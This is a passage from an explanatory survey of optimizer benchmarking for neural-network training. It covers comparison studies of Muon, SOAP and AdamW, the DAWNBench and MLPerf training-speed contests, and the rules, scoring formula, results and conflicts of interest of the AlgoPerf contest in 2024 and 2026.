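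In June 2026, Wen, Dang and colleagues, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, linked the shrinking gains to the usual constant weight decay. They proposed Hyperball, which instead fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of its updates. Combined with Muon, it needed 20% to 30% less data than methods with weight decay, or gave a speedup of about that size, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. A month later, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* reported that changing Muon's learning-rate schedule was enough to reproduce a Hyperball-style optimizer's behavior. Wen, who had previously tested other people's optimizers, had now proposed one that met the same objection about tuning.

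Evidence from larger models favors the matrix-based methods. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens at the chip company NVIDIA, and both SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The NVIDIA team modified SOAP to keep it stable with large batches and set learning rates by matching the typical size of each optimizer's updates, a kind of rule that Qiu and colleagues had already called incorrect for Muon.

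Even well-tuned comparisons can disagree if they use different batch sizes. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) retuned each optimizer for each batch size. A variant of SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 tokens, a variant of Shampoo had the lowest with 2 million, and the two were nearly tied at 1 million.

The winner can also depend on whether researchers give each optimizer the same amount of data or the same training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small models with a single GPU. Muon was better on all four workloads when both optimizers had processed the same amount of data, but AdamW was better on the two language models when both had run for the same time. Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time, though the share should be smaller with larger models and faster code.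 A lack of tuning also hurt Muon more. With one setting picked at random from the 23 candidates, its average loss during training was 13.7% above the best available, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

### Studies or a contest?

*Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey published in May, still describes AdamW as the reference optimizer for language models. Ranganath writes that papers differ so much in model size, data, schedule and tuning effort that readers often cannot tell whether an optimizer did better because it is a better algorithm or because it was better tuned.

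Dahl and colleagues had predicted something like this. They argue that supporters of a losing method can always find fault with how a study was done, and that the criticism may well be justified as long as researchers disagree about how to tune. They also object that such studies put the burden of proof on the wrong people, because an inventor can publish a claim with little effort and someone else then has to use thousands of GPU hours to check it.

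The arguments since 2025 support the first objection. Semenov, Wen and Qiu each led a careful comparison, but a practitioner who read all three would still not know whether Muon reduces the training data needed for a billion-parameter model by a tenth or by nearly a third.

But the studies have settled more than Dahl and colleagues' objection implies. Claims of a twofold speedup have mostly not held up in comparisons with a well-tuned AdamW, and several teams with different setups agree that matrix-based optimizers get more out of the same data. The objections were also specific enough to test. Qiu and colleagues, who criticized how large models were tuned, proposed scaling rules and measured the effect of leaving them out.

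A study can also answer questions that a ranking cannot. By training models of four sizes, Wen and colleagues found that the lead was shrinking, which a contest with one model of each kind would have missed. An outside team can include optimizers that nobody would enter and can change one setting at a time to find out why a method wins. A contest is better mainly for measuring how well each method does when someone who wants it to win has tuned it under the same limits as everyone else.

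## DAWNBench and MLPerf: contests in training speed

The first contests to time neural network training compared whole systems, including chips and software as well as the training algorithm. Stanford University ran DAWNBench from November 2017 to April 2018, and an industry consortium has run MLPerf Training since later that year. Training became far faster in both, but neither shows how much of the speedup came from better training algorithms.

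### From 13 days to 18 minutes

Some techniques that let a computer process more images per second during training also make the network less accurate or require more passes through the data. DAWNBench therefore measured the time a run took to reach a fixed accuracy. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first contest with several entrants to do so. On ImageNet the target was a top-5 accuracy of 93%, close to the level of the 2014 ImageNet winner. Teams could choose their own network, training algorithm, software and machine. A separate ranking compared the cost of runs on rented cloud computers.

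The slides *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses* list the main ImageNet results:

| Date | Team | Machine | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Stanford | one cloud machine | 13 days |
| December 2017 | Yuxin Wu | one server with older NVIDIA GPUs | 21 hours |
| January 2018 | DIU, a US Defense Department unit | one server with newer NVIDIA GPUs | 14 hours |
| April 2018 | Intel | 128 cloud machines without GPUs | about 3 hours |
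| April 2018 | fast.ai | one cloud machine with 8 newer GPUs | just under 3 hours |
| April 2018 | Google | a cluster of its own TPU chips | 30 minutes |
| August 2018 | fast.ai members and DIU | 16 cloud machines with 128 GPUs | 18 minutes |

Teams could keep submitting after the April deadline, and the best time eventually fell below three minutes. Costs also fell, with Google's cheapest run at $49.30, about 23 times less than the organizers' first entries, according to *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*.

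Most entries in the table differ in hardware as well as method. The fairest comparison is between DIU's January entry and fast.ai's April entry, because both used eight GPUs of the same type. The fast.ai entry took about a fifth of the time, so better software and training methods must account for most of the speedup, though the times alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### The fast.ai entry

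fast.ai is a small non-profit laboratory that teaches deep learning. Jeremy Howard, who had earlier publicized the Merck contest result for Kaggle, entered DAWNBench with a group of students ten days before the deadline. He wanted to show that a small group could compete with large companies.

The team first tried a learning-rate schedule called super-convergence, invented by Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory. It slowly raises the learning rate to an unusually high value while lowering the momentum. Smith reported that networks trained 5 to 10 times as fast with it. But Howard (2018) recalls in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* that no academic venue had accepted Smith's paper and no major software included the method.

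On CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures, the leading entry took a little over an hour to reach the target. The fast.ai team brought its own time down in several steps:

1. With the new schedule and a standard 50-layer network, training took about 15 minutes.
2. With an 18-layer network, it took 10 minutes.
3. Ben Johnson, a student working independently, changed how the network summarized its last layers and reached 6 minutes on one GPU.
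4. The team then used eight GPUs and a wider 34-layer network, and finished in under 3 minutes.

Only the first step introduced a new training algorithm, and its comparison with the earlier leader may also have involved a different network and machine. The later steps changed the network, the hardware or both. A reader who saw only the final ranking might credit the schedule with the whole improvement.

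The schedule worked less well on ImageNet, where runs with very high learning rates failed to reach 93%. The team turned to progressive resizing, which trains on small pictures first and larger ones later. Training began with pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, about a third as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224, which made the early passes much faster. It finished with pictures of 288 by 288, which gave the network more detail.

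The team also used half-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. The newest NVIDIA GPUs had special circuits for this arithmetic. Rounding everything to 16 bits ruins training, because many gradients are so small that they become zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large constant, which enlarges the gradients, and to divide by the same constant before updating the weights. The gain was smaller than it could have been because, as Coleman and colleagues found, the fast.ai program spent about 85% of its time on operations that did not use the special circuits.

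For the 18-minute run in August, the team added larger batches in the middle of training and removed weight decay from the batch normalization layers. It also tested the network on whole pictures instead of square crops. According to Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, this last change alone cut the time to the target by 23%. It did so by making the test easier to pass, not by making the network learn faster. The optimizer was still SGD with momentum, which Krizhevsky had used for AlexNet six years earlier.

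### How reliable the entries were, and what spread

ImageNet's validation labels were public, so teams could have tuned their entries to the test. Coleman and colleagues, who had organized the contest, checked for this with 2,864 new pictures from Flickr. On these, the fast.ai networks had a top-5 accuracy of 91.3% to 91.9%, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With so few pictures, much of that difference could be due to chance.

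The researchers also reran the leading entries. On one machine, fast.ai's program reached the target in four of five runs, and on four machines it did so in three of five. Google's entries, which did not use progressive resizing, reached the target every time. Progressive resizing thus made training faster but less reliable, which a ranking based on each team's best run would not show.

Half precision spread the furthest. Every entry with a GPU or similar chip in the first MLPerf round, in December 2018, used a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. By June 2026, several entrants were using 4-bit numbers for part of the work. At least one other training library, MosaicML's, adopted progressive resizing, which it calls *Progressive Image Resizing* and credits to fast.ai. The method works only for images, and only with networks that accept images of different sizes.

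Super-convergence is the closest case here to what Dahl and colleagues hope AlgoPerf will do, because a contest drew attention to a training method that reviewers had rejected. But part of the credit went to the wrong method, as with pretraining in speech recognition. In a passage that Howard quotes, Amazon credited "Super-Convergence and other advanced optimization techniques" with training ImageNet in about three hours on one machine. That was the fast.ai entry's time, and for that entry the team had given up on very high learning rates and used progressive resizing.

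### MLPerf's closed division

Because DAWNBench teams could change almost anything, buyers could not use the results to compare machines. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason for MLPerf's stricter rules. MLPerf's organizers publish a reference program for each test that defines the network, the training procedure and the target. The MLPerf consortium later became MLCommons, which also runs AlgoPerf.

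In MLPerf's closed division, entrants may rewrite the program for their own chips but must keep the mathematics the same, including the network, its starting weights, the optimizer and the order of the data. They can adjust only a few hyperparameters, mainly the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. These can vary because a system with more chips needs larger batches to keep them all busy. In two of the original seven tests, entrants could also choose between Adam and a close variant.

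MLPerf has an unusual rule to deal with unequal tuning: after the entries are in, a company may copy another's hyperparameters and resubmit its result, provided it changes nothing else. This keeps a good chip from losing because its maker had less time to tune them. This rule would not suit a contest between training algorithms, where tuning is part of what the judges have to compare.

Luck also affects the times, since the same program can need more passes through the data with one random start than with another. In the early rounds, entrants ran each vision test five times and the others ten times. The organizers dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page, the remaining uncertainty is roughly 2.5% for vision tests and 5% for others. The organizers also correct the time of any entry that needed fewer passes than the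 reference program does with the same hyperparameters. An entry would therefore gain no advantage from a training algorithm that needed fewer passes, which makes sense in a contest between machines.

The organizers can still change the reference algorithm. Between the first two rounds, they allowed LARS, an optimizer that sets the step size separately for each layer, for image classification with very large batches. In the six months between those rounds, the best results on 16 chips became 1.3 times as fast on average, although the hardware had not changed and some targets were higher. The fastest entries also used 5.5 times as many chips on average. Mattson and colleagues attribute the gains partly to better software and partly to rule changes such as allowing LARS, but they do not separate the two, so the published times do not show how much LARS contributed.

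### Who enters and who wins

The entrants are mostly companies that sell chips, servers or cloud computing. MLCommons (2026) lists 24 organizations in the June 2026 round, including NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Dell, Oracle and CoreWeave. They entered 95 systems with 13 kinds of accelerator, the specialized chips that do most of the calculation. AMD's entries in that round were its first to use several machines together (AMD, 2026).

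NVIDIA leads by a wide margin. Its systems were fastest on every test in NVIDIA's summary of the November 2025 round, and again in November 2026. In the latest round, 80% of the closed-division entries ran on its hardware, according to NVIDIA (2026), and only NVIDIA's chips had results on all seven tests. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own TPU chips and some on NVIDIA GPUs.

The closed division is good at measuring gains from hardware and its software, as one result from that round shows. Using 1,024 of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin GPUs, training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, reached the target in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes on the same number of previous-generation GPUs. The network, the reference algorithm and the number of chips were the same, so nearly all of the twofold gain must come from the new hardware and the software written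 for it.

Some tests can be finished in a few minutes partly because they cover only part of a full training run. MLCommons describes the smaller GPT-OSS test, for example, as a "representative sliver" of one. Using part of a run is reasonable for comparing chips, which do much the same calculations at every stage, but it would be risky for comparing optimizers, since Wen and colleagues found that which optimizer is ahead can change late in training.

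### The open division and the missing run

MLPerf also has an open division, which is meant to encourage new ideas. Entrants must keep the same data and measure of accuracy, but may change the network, the optimizer or how the data is prepared. Because they still choose their own machines, the division has the same problem as DAWNBench.

Consider an invented example. Last year's entry trained a network with AdamW on 64 chips in 100 minutes. This year's entry uses a new optimizer on 256 chips of the same kind and takes 50 minutes. It is twice as fast on four times the chips, and its inventor says that the optimizer made the difference. The two causes multiply:

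total speedup = speedup from the extra chips × speedup from the optimizer

The total is 2, but nobody has measured either factor. The missing run is AdamW on 256 chips, and the verdict depends entirely on how long it would have taken:

| AdamW's time on 256 chips | Speedup from the chips | Speedup from the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 4 | 0.5 (it takes twice as long) |
| 50 minutes | 2 | 1 (no difference) |
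| 80 minutes | 1.25 | 1.6 |

All three rows are plausible, because real systems vary greatly in how much they gain from extra chips. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that using four times as many GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 time from 16 minutes to about four. Coleman and colleagues, however, describe a translation network from the first MLPerf round that trained only 3.6 times as fast on 24 times as many machines. The machines processed data only 10.9 times as fast because they spent time exchanging results. The much larger batches also meant that the network needed six passes through the data instead of two, which cut the speedup to a third of 10.9, or about 3.6.

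Running AdamW on 256 chips would supply the missing comparison, but only for that number of chips. Suppose it takes 60 minutes, so the new optimizer is 1.2 times as fast. On 64 chips, the new optimizer might take 95 minutes and AdamW 100, a speedup of only 1.05. This could happen if the new optimizer works better with large batches, as LARS was designed to do. The optimizer's share of the improvement would then depend on the number of chips. A new network or a different precision would add further unknowns, each requiring additional runs.

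### What a contest for training algorithms must hold fixed

To compare training algorithms by time, the organizers must fix the type and number of chips, the network, the data and the target. They also need to fix how they measure accuracy, as the fast.ai team's use of uncropped test pictures shows. Arithmetic precision and data-loading code should be the same for everyone, or a team could win with better engineering. Entrants also need equal limits on tuning, as the published optimizer comparisons showed.

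AlgoPerf follows this approach. It uses fixed hardware and a limited programming interface that, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), excludes gains from changes to the model or data pipeline. The NanoGPT speedrun also fixes the hardware but lets contestants change the model.

Organizers could avoid the hardware problem by counting steps instead of minutes, since the step count is nearly the same on any machine. But a step of Muon or SOAP takes longer than a step of AdamW, and practitioners pay for the extra time. A contest that measures time on one machine accounts for this, but its ranking may not hold on a machine with many more chips, where batches are larger and the extra calculations may be easier to divide among the chips.

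## AlgoPerf: a contest for training algorithms alone

AlgoPerf, the contest that Dahl and colleagues designed, measures how quickly different algorithms train the same networks on the same machines. MLCommons held the first round in 2024, and the winner needed 28% less training time than a well-tuned standard method. Members of the MLCommons working group reported a second set of results in a paper dated September 2026. Those results show how much such a ranking can depend on software, targets and tuning rules.

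### What an entrant may change

The organizers supply a complete training program for each workload, with the data, the network, the loss function and the code that measures accuracy. In the first round, an entrant wrote four functions that fitted into this program:

1. One sets up whatever the algorithm has to store, such as AdamW's running averages, and can define the learning-rate schedule.
2. One changes the weights at each step, so it contains the optimizer.
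3. One selects the examples for each batch.
4. One gives the batch size for each workload.

An entry must treat every workload by the same rules, except that batch sizes may differ because some optimizers use more memory than others. Entrants can change the strength of dropout in networks that already use it, but they can't add dropout layers or new ways of altering the training images. They also can't write faster code for basic GPU operations, since that would speed up any method.

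Entrants could still cheat by writing a program that recognizes a workload from the shapes of its weight matrices and looks up settings they had found in advance. Dahl and colleagues forbid this, and a jury decides doubtful cases by the spirit of the rules. A program is allowed to treat convolutional layers differently from other layers, because that would also make sense on a network the entrants had never seen.

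These restrictions exclude some legitimate methods, such as K-FAC, an optimizer that needs detailed information about a network's structure that the contest software does not provide. Dahl and colleagues concede this and say they preferred to err on the side of isolating the training algorithm.

### Targets and time limits

The clock stops when the network reaches a target on validation data, which are examples outside the training set. In 2024 every run used a machine with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs. There were eight workloads:

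| Task | Network | Target | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | DLRM | loss of 0.1237 | 2.1 hours |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | U-Net | similarity of 0.7237 | 2.5 hours |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | ResNet-50 | 22.6% errors | 17.5 hours |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | Vision Transformer | 22.7% errors | 21.5 hours |
| Recognizing speech | Conformer | 8.6% word errors | 17.0 hours |
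| Recognizing speech | DeepSpeech | 12.0% word errors | 15.4 hours |
| Predicting properties of molecules | graph network | average precision of 0.281 | 5.1 hours |
| Translating text | Transformer | BLEU score of 30.8 | 13.4 hours |

To set a target, Dahl and colleagues tuned four standard optimizers on the workload, trying 200 settings for each and giving each run three-quarters of the time limit. They then trained 20 more networks with the best setting, each from a different random start, and took the median of their best errors as the target, so that a single lucky run could not make it too hard.

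AlgoPerf measures time because an entrant can define a "step" in almost any way. Among the organizers' own trial entries, SAM, which calculates two gradients per step, scored 0.73 when they counted steps but only 0.12 when they counted time.

To keep entrants from fitting their algorithms too closely to the eight known workloads, the organizers also prepared three variants of each, with small changes such as a different activation function (the simple rule a network applies to each sum). Entrants knew all the possible variants, but not which ones the organizers would draw at random after the deadline. In 2024 the organizers drew six, one for each dataset. An entry that failed on a variant, or took more than four times as long as the fastest entry, lost its credit for the original workload.

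### Two tracks for tuning

In the external-tuning track, an entrant supplies a range of hyperparameter values or a list of five settings. The organizers train with five settings on each workload and count only the fastest successful run, as if the five had run in parallel on separate machines. They repeat this five times with new random starts and take the median time. Dahl and colleagues had planned 20 settings, but the organizers cut the number to save computation and to make it harder to fit an entry to particular workloads.

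In the self-tuning track, an entry gets a single run per repetition, and any time it spends trying out settings counts toward its training time. The 2024 time limits in this track were three times as long as in the other track. Before the contest, an entrant can also search without limit for one good setting, provided the entry then uses it on every workload.

Dahl and colleagues' trial entries suggest that these rules reward methods that are easy to tune. Two kinds of SGD with momentum had produced the targets for three of the eight workloads when each could try 200 hyperparameter settings. When each could try only 20, drawn from broad ranges, both scored zero because they did not reliably reach any target.

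### From training times to a score

The score has to combine times on very different workloads. For each workload, the organizers divide an entry's time by that of the fastest entry. Call this ratio r. An entry's performance profile, ρ(τ), is the share of workloads on which r is at most τ. The score is the area under the profile between 1 and 4, divided by 3 so that a perfect score is 1:

score = (1/3) × ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ

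The score is also the average of a credit for each workload, which is (4 − r)/3, or zero if r is above 4 or the entry missed the target. Suppose entry A takes 10 hours on each of two workloads and never reaches the target on a third, while entry B takes 15, 20 and 12 hours on the three.

| Workload | A's time | B's time | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0.83 |
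| Second | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Third | never | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0.67 | 0.83 |

B wins although A is faster on two of the three workloads. This suits the aim of finding a general-purpose method, since someone with a new problem does not know whether it will resemble the third workload. Someone who trains only networks like the first two should still choose A, so the organizers also publish the times for each workload.

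An entry's score depends on the other entries. In 2024 the entry CASPR Adaptive was so fast on the molecule workload that several others took more than four times as long on that workload or its variant, and lost their credit for it.

### The 2024 results

According to MLCommons, the first round drew 18 submissions from 10 teams, and the organizers could score 15 of the submissions. The baseline was NadamW, with warmup and a gradually falling learning rate. The table gives the main results in the external-tuning track and leaves out four entries that scored below the baseline.

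| Entry | Score | Workloads credited, of 8 | Time saved against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.778 | 7 | 28% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.708 | 6 | 27% |
| Generalized Adam | 0.638 | 6 | 11% |
| Cyclic LR (NadamW with a repeating schedule) | 0.630 | 6 | 11% |
| NadamP (a modified NadamW) | 0.591 | 6 | 3% |
| Baseline | 0.571 | 6 | – |
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.472 | 4 | 24% |

MLCommons describes the winner, Shampoo, as 28% faster than the baseline. This means Shampoo took 28% less time, so it trained about 1.4 times as fast. The figure is a geometric mean over the eight workloads, and it uses the time limit where an entry missed a target. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* warns that this penalty is weak. CASPR Adaptive, for example, comes third in time saved although it earned credit on only half the workloads.

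Shampoo won because it was consistent, although it was fastest on only two workloads and took more than twice as long as Schedule-Free AdamW on translation. No entry reached every target. Only Generalized Adam, which tried several standard optimizers, reliably reached the ResNet-50 target. Shampoo and the baseline each reached it in at least one of their five repetitions, but the rules required at least three.

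Shampoo's 28% saving was partly due to a baseline that standard methods could beat. Generalized Adam and Cyclic LR, which both used familiar optimizers, each saved 11% against it. Shampoo saved 19% compared with Generalized Adam, which is a better estimate of its advantage over well-tuned standard methods.

Shampoo's lead over second-place Schedule-Free AdamW was also less secure than it appears from the scores. Schedule-Free AdamW reached the target on the molecule workload but got no credit for it because it was too slow on the workload's variant. Without that penalty, it would have scored about 0.77 based on the published times, almost level with Shampoo. Removing the molecule workload would put Schedule-Free AdamW first, by 0.81 to 0.77, while removing any other workload would leave Shampoo first.

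In the self-tuning track, a different version of Schedule-Free AdamW won with a score of 0.854. The baseline scored 0.819, and the next-best entry only 0.331. The winner's average time was about 8% shorter than the baseline's, although it was slower on three workloads. More impressively, it took about 10% less time than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both trained successfully, even though that baseline had the advantage of trying five settings in parallel.

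### How Shampoo works

Because AdamW scales each weight's step separately, it ignores correlations between weights. Suppose the loss depends strongly on the sum of two weights and weakly on their difference. Both weights have large gradients, so AdamW shrinks both steps by the same amount, and the difference changes slowly. A method that accounted for the correlation could make small changes to the sum and larger ones to the difference.

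Storing the correlation between every pair of weights would take far too much memory. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, and a table of all their pairs would have a trillion entries. Shampoo instead keeps one table for the rows and one for the columns, with a million entries each. If G is the matrix of gradients, the first table, L, is a running average of G × Gᵀ, and the second, R, is a running average of Gᵀ × G. In its basic form, Shampoo computes

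new W = W − η × L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

L and R serve the same purpose as v in AdamW, and their fourth roots together correspond to the square root of v. Calculating the roots of large matrices is slow, so the winning entry from Meta divided the work among the GPUs.

*Purifying Shampoo* (2025) reran that entry on several of the contest's workloads and examined its practical adjustments. The entry recalculated the roots only once every 100 steps and used grafting, which takes the size of each layer's step from Adam and the direction from Shampoo. The contest therefore tested a mixture of the two optimizers, and the win does not show how well Shampoo's basic formula would have done alone.

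### How Schedule-Free AdamW works

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end so that the weights settle instead of jumping around their best values. The learning rate schedule must specify in advance when training will finish. Schedule-Free AdamW, by Aaron Defazio and Alice Yang of Meta, Konstantin Mishchenko of Samsung and others, averages the weights instead. If a weight keeps jumping between 9 and 11, its average soon gets close to 10.

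The method keeps three versions of the weights. The first, z, moves by AdamW-style steps. The second, x, is a running average of z and provides the finished network. The third, y, lies between them:

y = (1 − β) × x + β × z

At each step, the program calculates the gradient at y, uses it to move z, and updates the average x. These updates don't depend on the length of the run, so a user can stop whenever the network is good enough. The method still has a learning rate and other hyperparameters, but the self-tuning entry used the same values for all workloads.

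Other methods also aim to remove the need for tuning. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) compared several of them on AlgoPerf's eight workloads. Schedule-Free AdamW reached seven targets, and none of the others reached more than five. The comparison is approximate because the paper took Schedule-Free AdamW's times from the contest and ran the other methods on different hardware.

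### The 2026 round

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report new results for the self-tuning track only. The organizers had changed several rules:

- They added a ninth workload, a small language model trained on web text.
- They replaced the eight V100 GPUs with four newer A100s and set new time limits.
- They cut the extra time for self-tuning from three times the external-tuning limit to one and a half times.
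- They added a fifth function, which prepares the network for evaluation, for instance by switching to averaged weights.
- They ran each entry three times instead of five.

The new scores cover only the nine base workloads and exclude the held-out variants. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* had proposed dropping the variants because they hardly changed the order of the 2024 entries and took a lot of work to design and run. The organizers admitted that having the variants may have discouraged overfitting, an effect that a comparison of scores cannot reveal. They suggested that one or two additional workloads would give similar protection, but entrants know about an added workload in advance. The 2026 contest therefore has nothing comparable to a hidden test set.

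The 13 entries are versions of seven methods, written in one of two software frameworks, PyTorch or JAX.

| Rank | Entry | Framework | Score | Targets reached, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | PyTorch | 0.568 | 6 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | PyTorch | 0.519 | 6 |
| 3 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | PyTorch | 0.467 | 5 |
| 4 | NadamW, the 2024 baseline | JAX | 0.451 | 5 |
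| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | JAX | 0.441 | 5 |
| 6 | Muon | PyTorch | 0.423 | 4 |
| 7 | Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | JAX | 0.411 | 5 |
| 8 | NadamW, new settings | JAX | 0.384 | 4 |
| 9 | Cautious NadamW | JAX | 0.314 | 4 |
| 10 | Muon | JAX | 0.285 | 3 |
| 11 | Lion | PyTorch | 0.278 | 4 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix | PyTorch | 0.246 | 3 |
| 13 | Single-worker DiLoCo | JAX | 0.130 | 2 |

Cautious NadamW changes a weight only when the current gradient and the momentum have the same sign. Lion uses only the sign of the momentum. DiLoCo runs AdamW for many steps, then makes one larger correction based on their combined result.

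Schedule-Free AdamW won again, but once more no entry reached every target, and this time none reached the one for ResNet-50. The method's first version mishandled batch normalization on that network. It collected the statistics used for evaluation at y, but evaluated the network at x. Version 2 collects them at x, with an extra calculation every third step. Training became stable, but the network still missed the target.

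The second-place entry was listed as AdEMAMix but was in practice a well-tuned AdamW, so anyone who read only the names on the leaderboard would have credited the wrong algorithm. AdEMAMix adds a slow average of old gradients to AdamW and phases it in gradually. The second-place entry phased it in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads run for only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the slow average had almost no effect. The other AdEMAMix entry did use the slow average and came twelfth.

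### What the 2026 ranking depends on

Scores depended on the framework as well as the algorithm. Version 2 of Schedule-Free AdamW scored 0.568 in PyTorch and 0.441 in JAX, a gap more than twice the one between first and second place. A training step took 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX on ResNet-50, but less than a fifth as long on DeepSpeech. The PyTorch version reached the target on DeepSpeech but missed it on the Vision Transformer, and the JAX version did the opposite. The old NadamW baseline came first among the JAX entries.

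The organizers had already worked on this problem in 2024. Before they improved the software, the workload for predicting clicks took 68% longer in PyTorch than in JAX, and the two frameworks started some layers with different random weights by default. The organizers reduced the differences in time to about 12% or less. For 2026 they had to switch off a fast JAX routine for DeepSpeech because it calculated gradients incorrectly, and they are still investigating the gap on the image networks. Without this kind of maintenance, a contest that measures real time would partly compare software.

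Small changes to the targets also affect the ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated it with every target 10% easier, the JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW rose from fifth to first, and the genuine AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth to second. The entry equivalent to AdamW fell from second to seventh. With targets 12% easier, the PyTorch version of Muon came first. However, relaxing every target by the same percentage makes some much easier to reach than others. NadamW reached the relaxed target for predicting clicks in about 5% of the time it had needed for the original target, but on the language model it still needed about 75%.

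By contrast, counting steps instead of time changed the ranking little. The top four stayed the same, and Muon in PyTorch moved up from sixth to fifth. This test is limited because an entry that ran out of time got no credit for needing few steps.

The tuning rules explain much of Muon's modest result. Kasimbeg and colleagues drew 100 settings for each of four optimizers and trained with them on all nine workloads. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time needed to reach the target, so a score of 2 means the run needed half the limit. If a run missed its target, they estimated the time it would have needed from its progress, and scored it zero if that was more than twice the limit.

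| Optimizer | Best single setting for all workloads | Best setting for each workload |
|---|---|---|
| NadamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon is slightly behind NadamW when both must use one setting for all workloads, but about 30% ahead when each can be tuned separately for every workload. Picking the best of 100 results makes every method look better than it is, but the pattern fits the studies of language models in which a carefully tuned Muon beat AdamW. The self-tuning ranking is therefore useful to someone who lacks the resources to tune, but it is a poor guide for a company that will tune for months before one large training run.

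In this experiment, only 1% of DiLoCo's settings did very badly, compared with about 70% for NadamW and Muon, and Kasimbeg and colleagues call DiLoCo the most robust of the four. But the learning rates they tried for DiLoCo differed by a factor of about 3, while those for NadamW differed by a factor of 500. Almost any optimizer would look robust if it were tested only on a narrow range of sensible values, a problem Dahl and colleagues had warned about.

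The competing Muon entries also show how tuning affects scores. The PyTorch entry divided Muon's matrix calculations among the GPUs, while the JAX entry repeated them on each one. With the JAX entry's settings, dividing the calculations raised Muon's score by only 0.017. Better settings then raised it by another 0.109.

### The cost of neutral scoring

Scoring the 2024 entries took more than 4,000 training runs and about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines, with an average of 3,469 hours for each external-tuning entry and 1,847 for each self-tuning entry. The total was nearly 400,000 GPU hours, compared with about 30,000 for Semenov and colleagues' study of 11 optimizers, which used different GPUs.

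Under the original rules, teams would have had to pay for the scoring themselves. Dahl and colleagues estimated that fully tuning and testing one entry would take about 23,000 machine hours. They offered a cheaper set of three workloads on which teams without funds could qualify for support. MLCommons then dropped the requirement that entrants report their own results, and Google supplied the computing to score all entries. This removed the largest barrier for universities, although teams still have to pay for their own experiments before entering.

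The 2026 rules require much less computing. With the new time limits and three repetitions, a self-tuning entry can use at most about 330 hours of timed training, on a machine with half as many GPUs. The organizers achieved part of this reduction by dropping the held-out variants, which gave up some protection against overfitting. Google again paid for the computing, with a cloud grant.

Even the 2024 bill is small for a large AI company. Dahl and colleagues point out that groups training very large language models routinely run experiments that cost far more. If the contest saved such companies a few percent of their training time, it would pay for itself many times over. The expense is a bigger problem for the contest's independence, because few organizations can afford to be the neutral scorer, and most of those develop training algorithms themselves.

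### Entrants and organizers

In 2024 the self-tuning track had five entries from four teams, and only one beat the baseline. In slides for a 2025 conference, the organizers asked for help testing SOAP, Muon and AdEMAMix. The 2026 results included Muon and AdEMAMix but not SOAP or Shampoo. The 2026 round also had no external-tuning results, so it cannot show whether the newer matrix-based optimizers beat the 2024 winner.

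A contest with few entrants can still produce a persuasive result. The 2012 ImageNet contest did so with only six teams because they included strong supporters of the established methods. AlgoPerf also does well in this respect. Dahl and colleagues had tuned their baselines over tens of thousands of runs, and Google researchers entered their own improved versions of Adam, so Shampoo beat opponents who knew how to tune the standard method.

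But some of these opponents also ran the contest. George Dahl, who co-chaired the working group, was on the teams behind three of the 2024 entries. Mike Rabbat of Meta helped shape the rules and was on the winning Shampoo team. People from Google or Meta took part in nine of the 15 scored entries. In 2026, working group members submitted some of the entries, and the results paper shared two authors with the paper that introduced Schedule-Free AdamW. Kasimbeg and colleagues thank Defazio, its lead inventor, for discussions that led to important fixes in the benchmark.

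MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page states that the organizers ran all the tests themselves, excluded the chairs and their organizations from prize money, and published the entries and training logs. The winner of each track could receive $25,000, but only if another entry from a team without ties to the chairs' employers also beat the baseline. Shampoo's team received the prize, but the team behind Schedule-Free AdamW, which won the self-tuning track, did not, because no other entry in that track beat the baseline.

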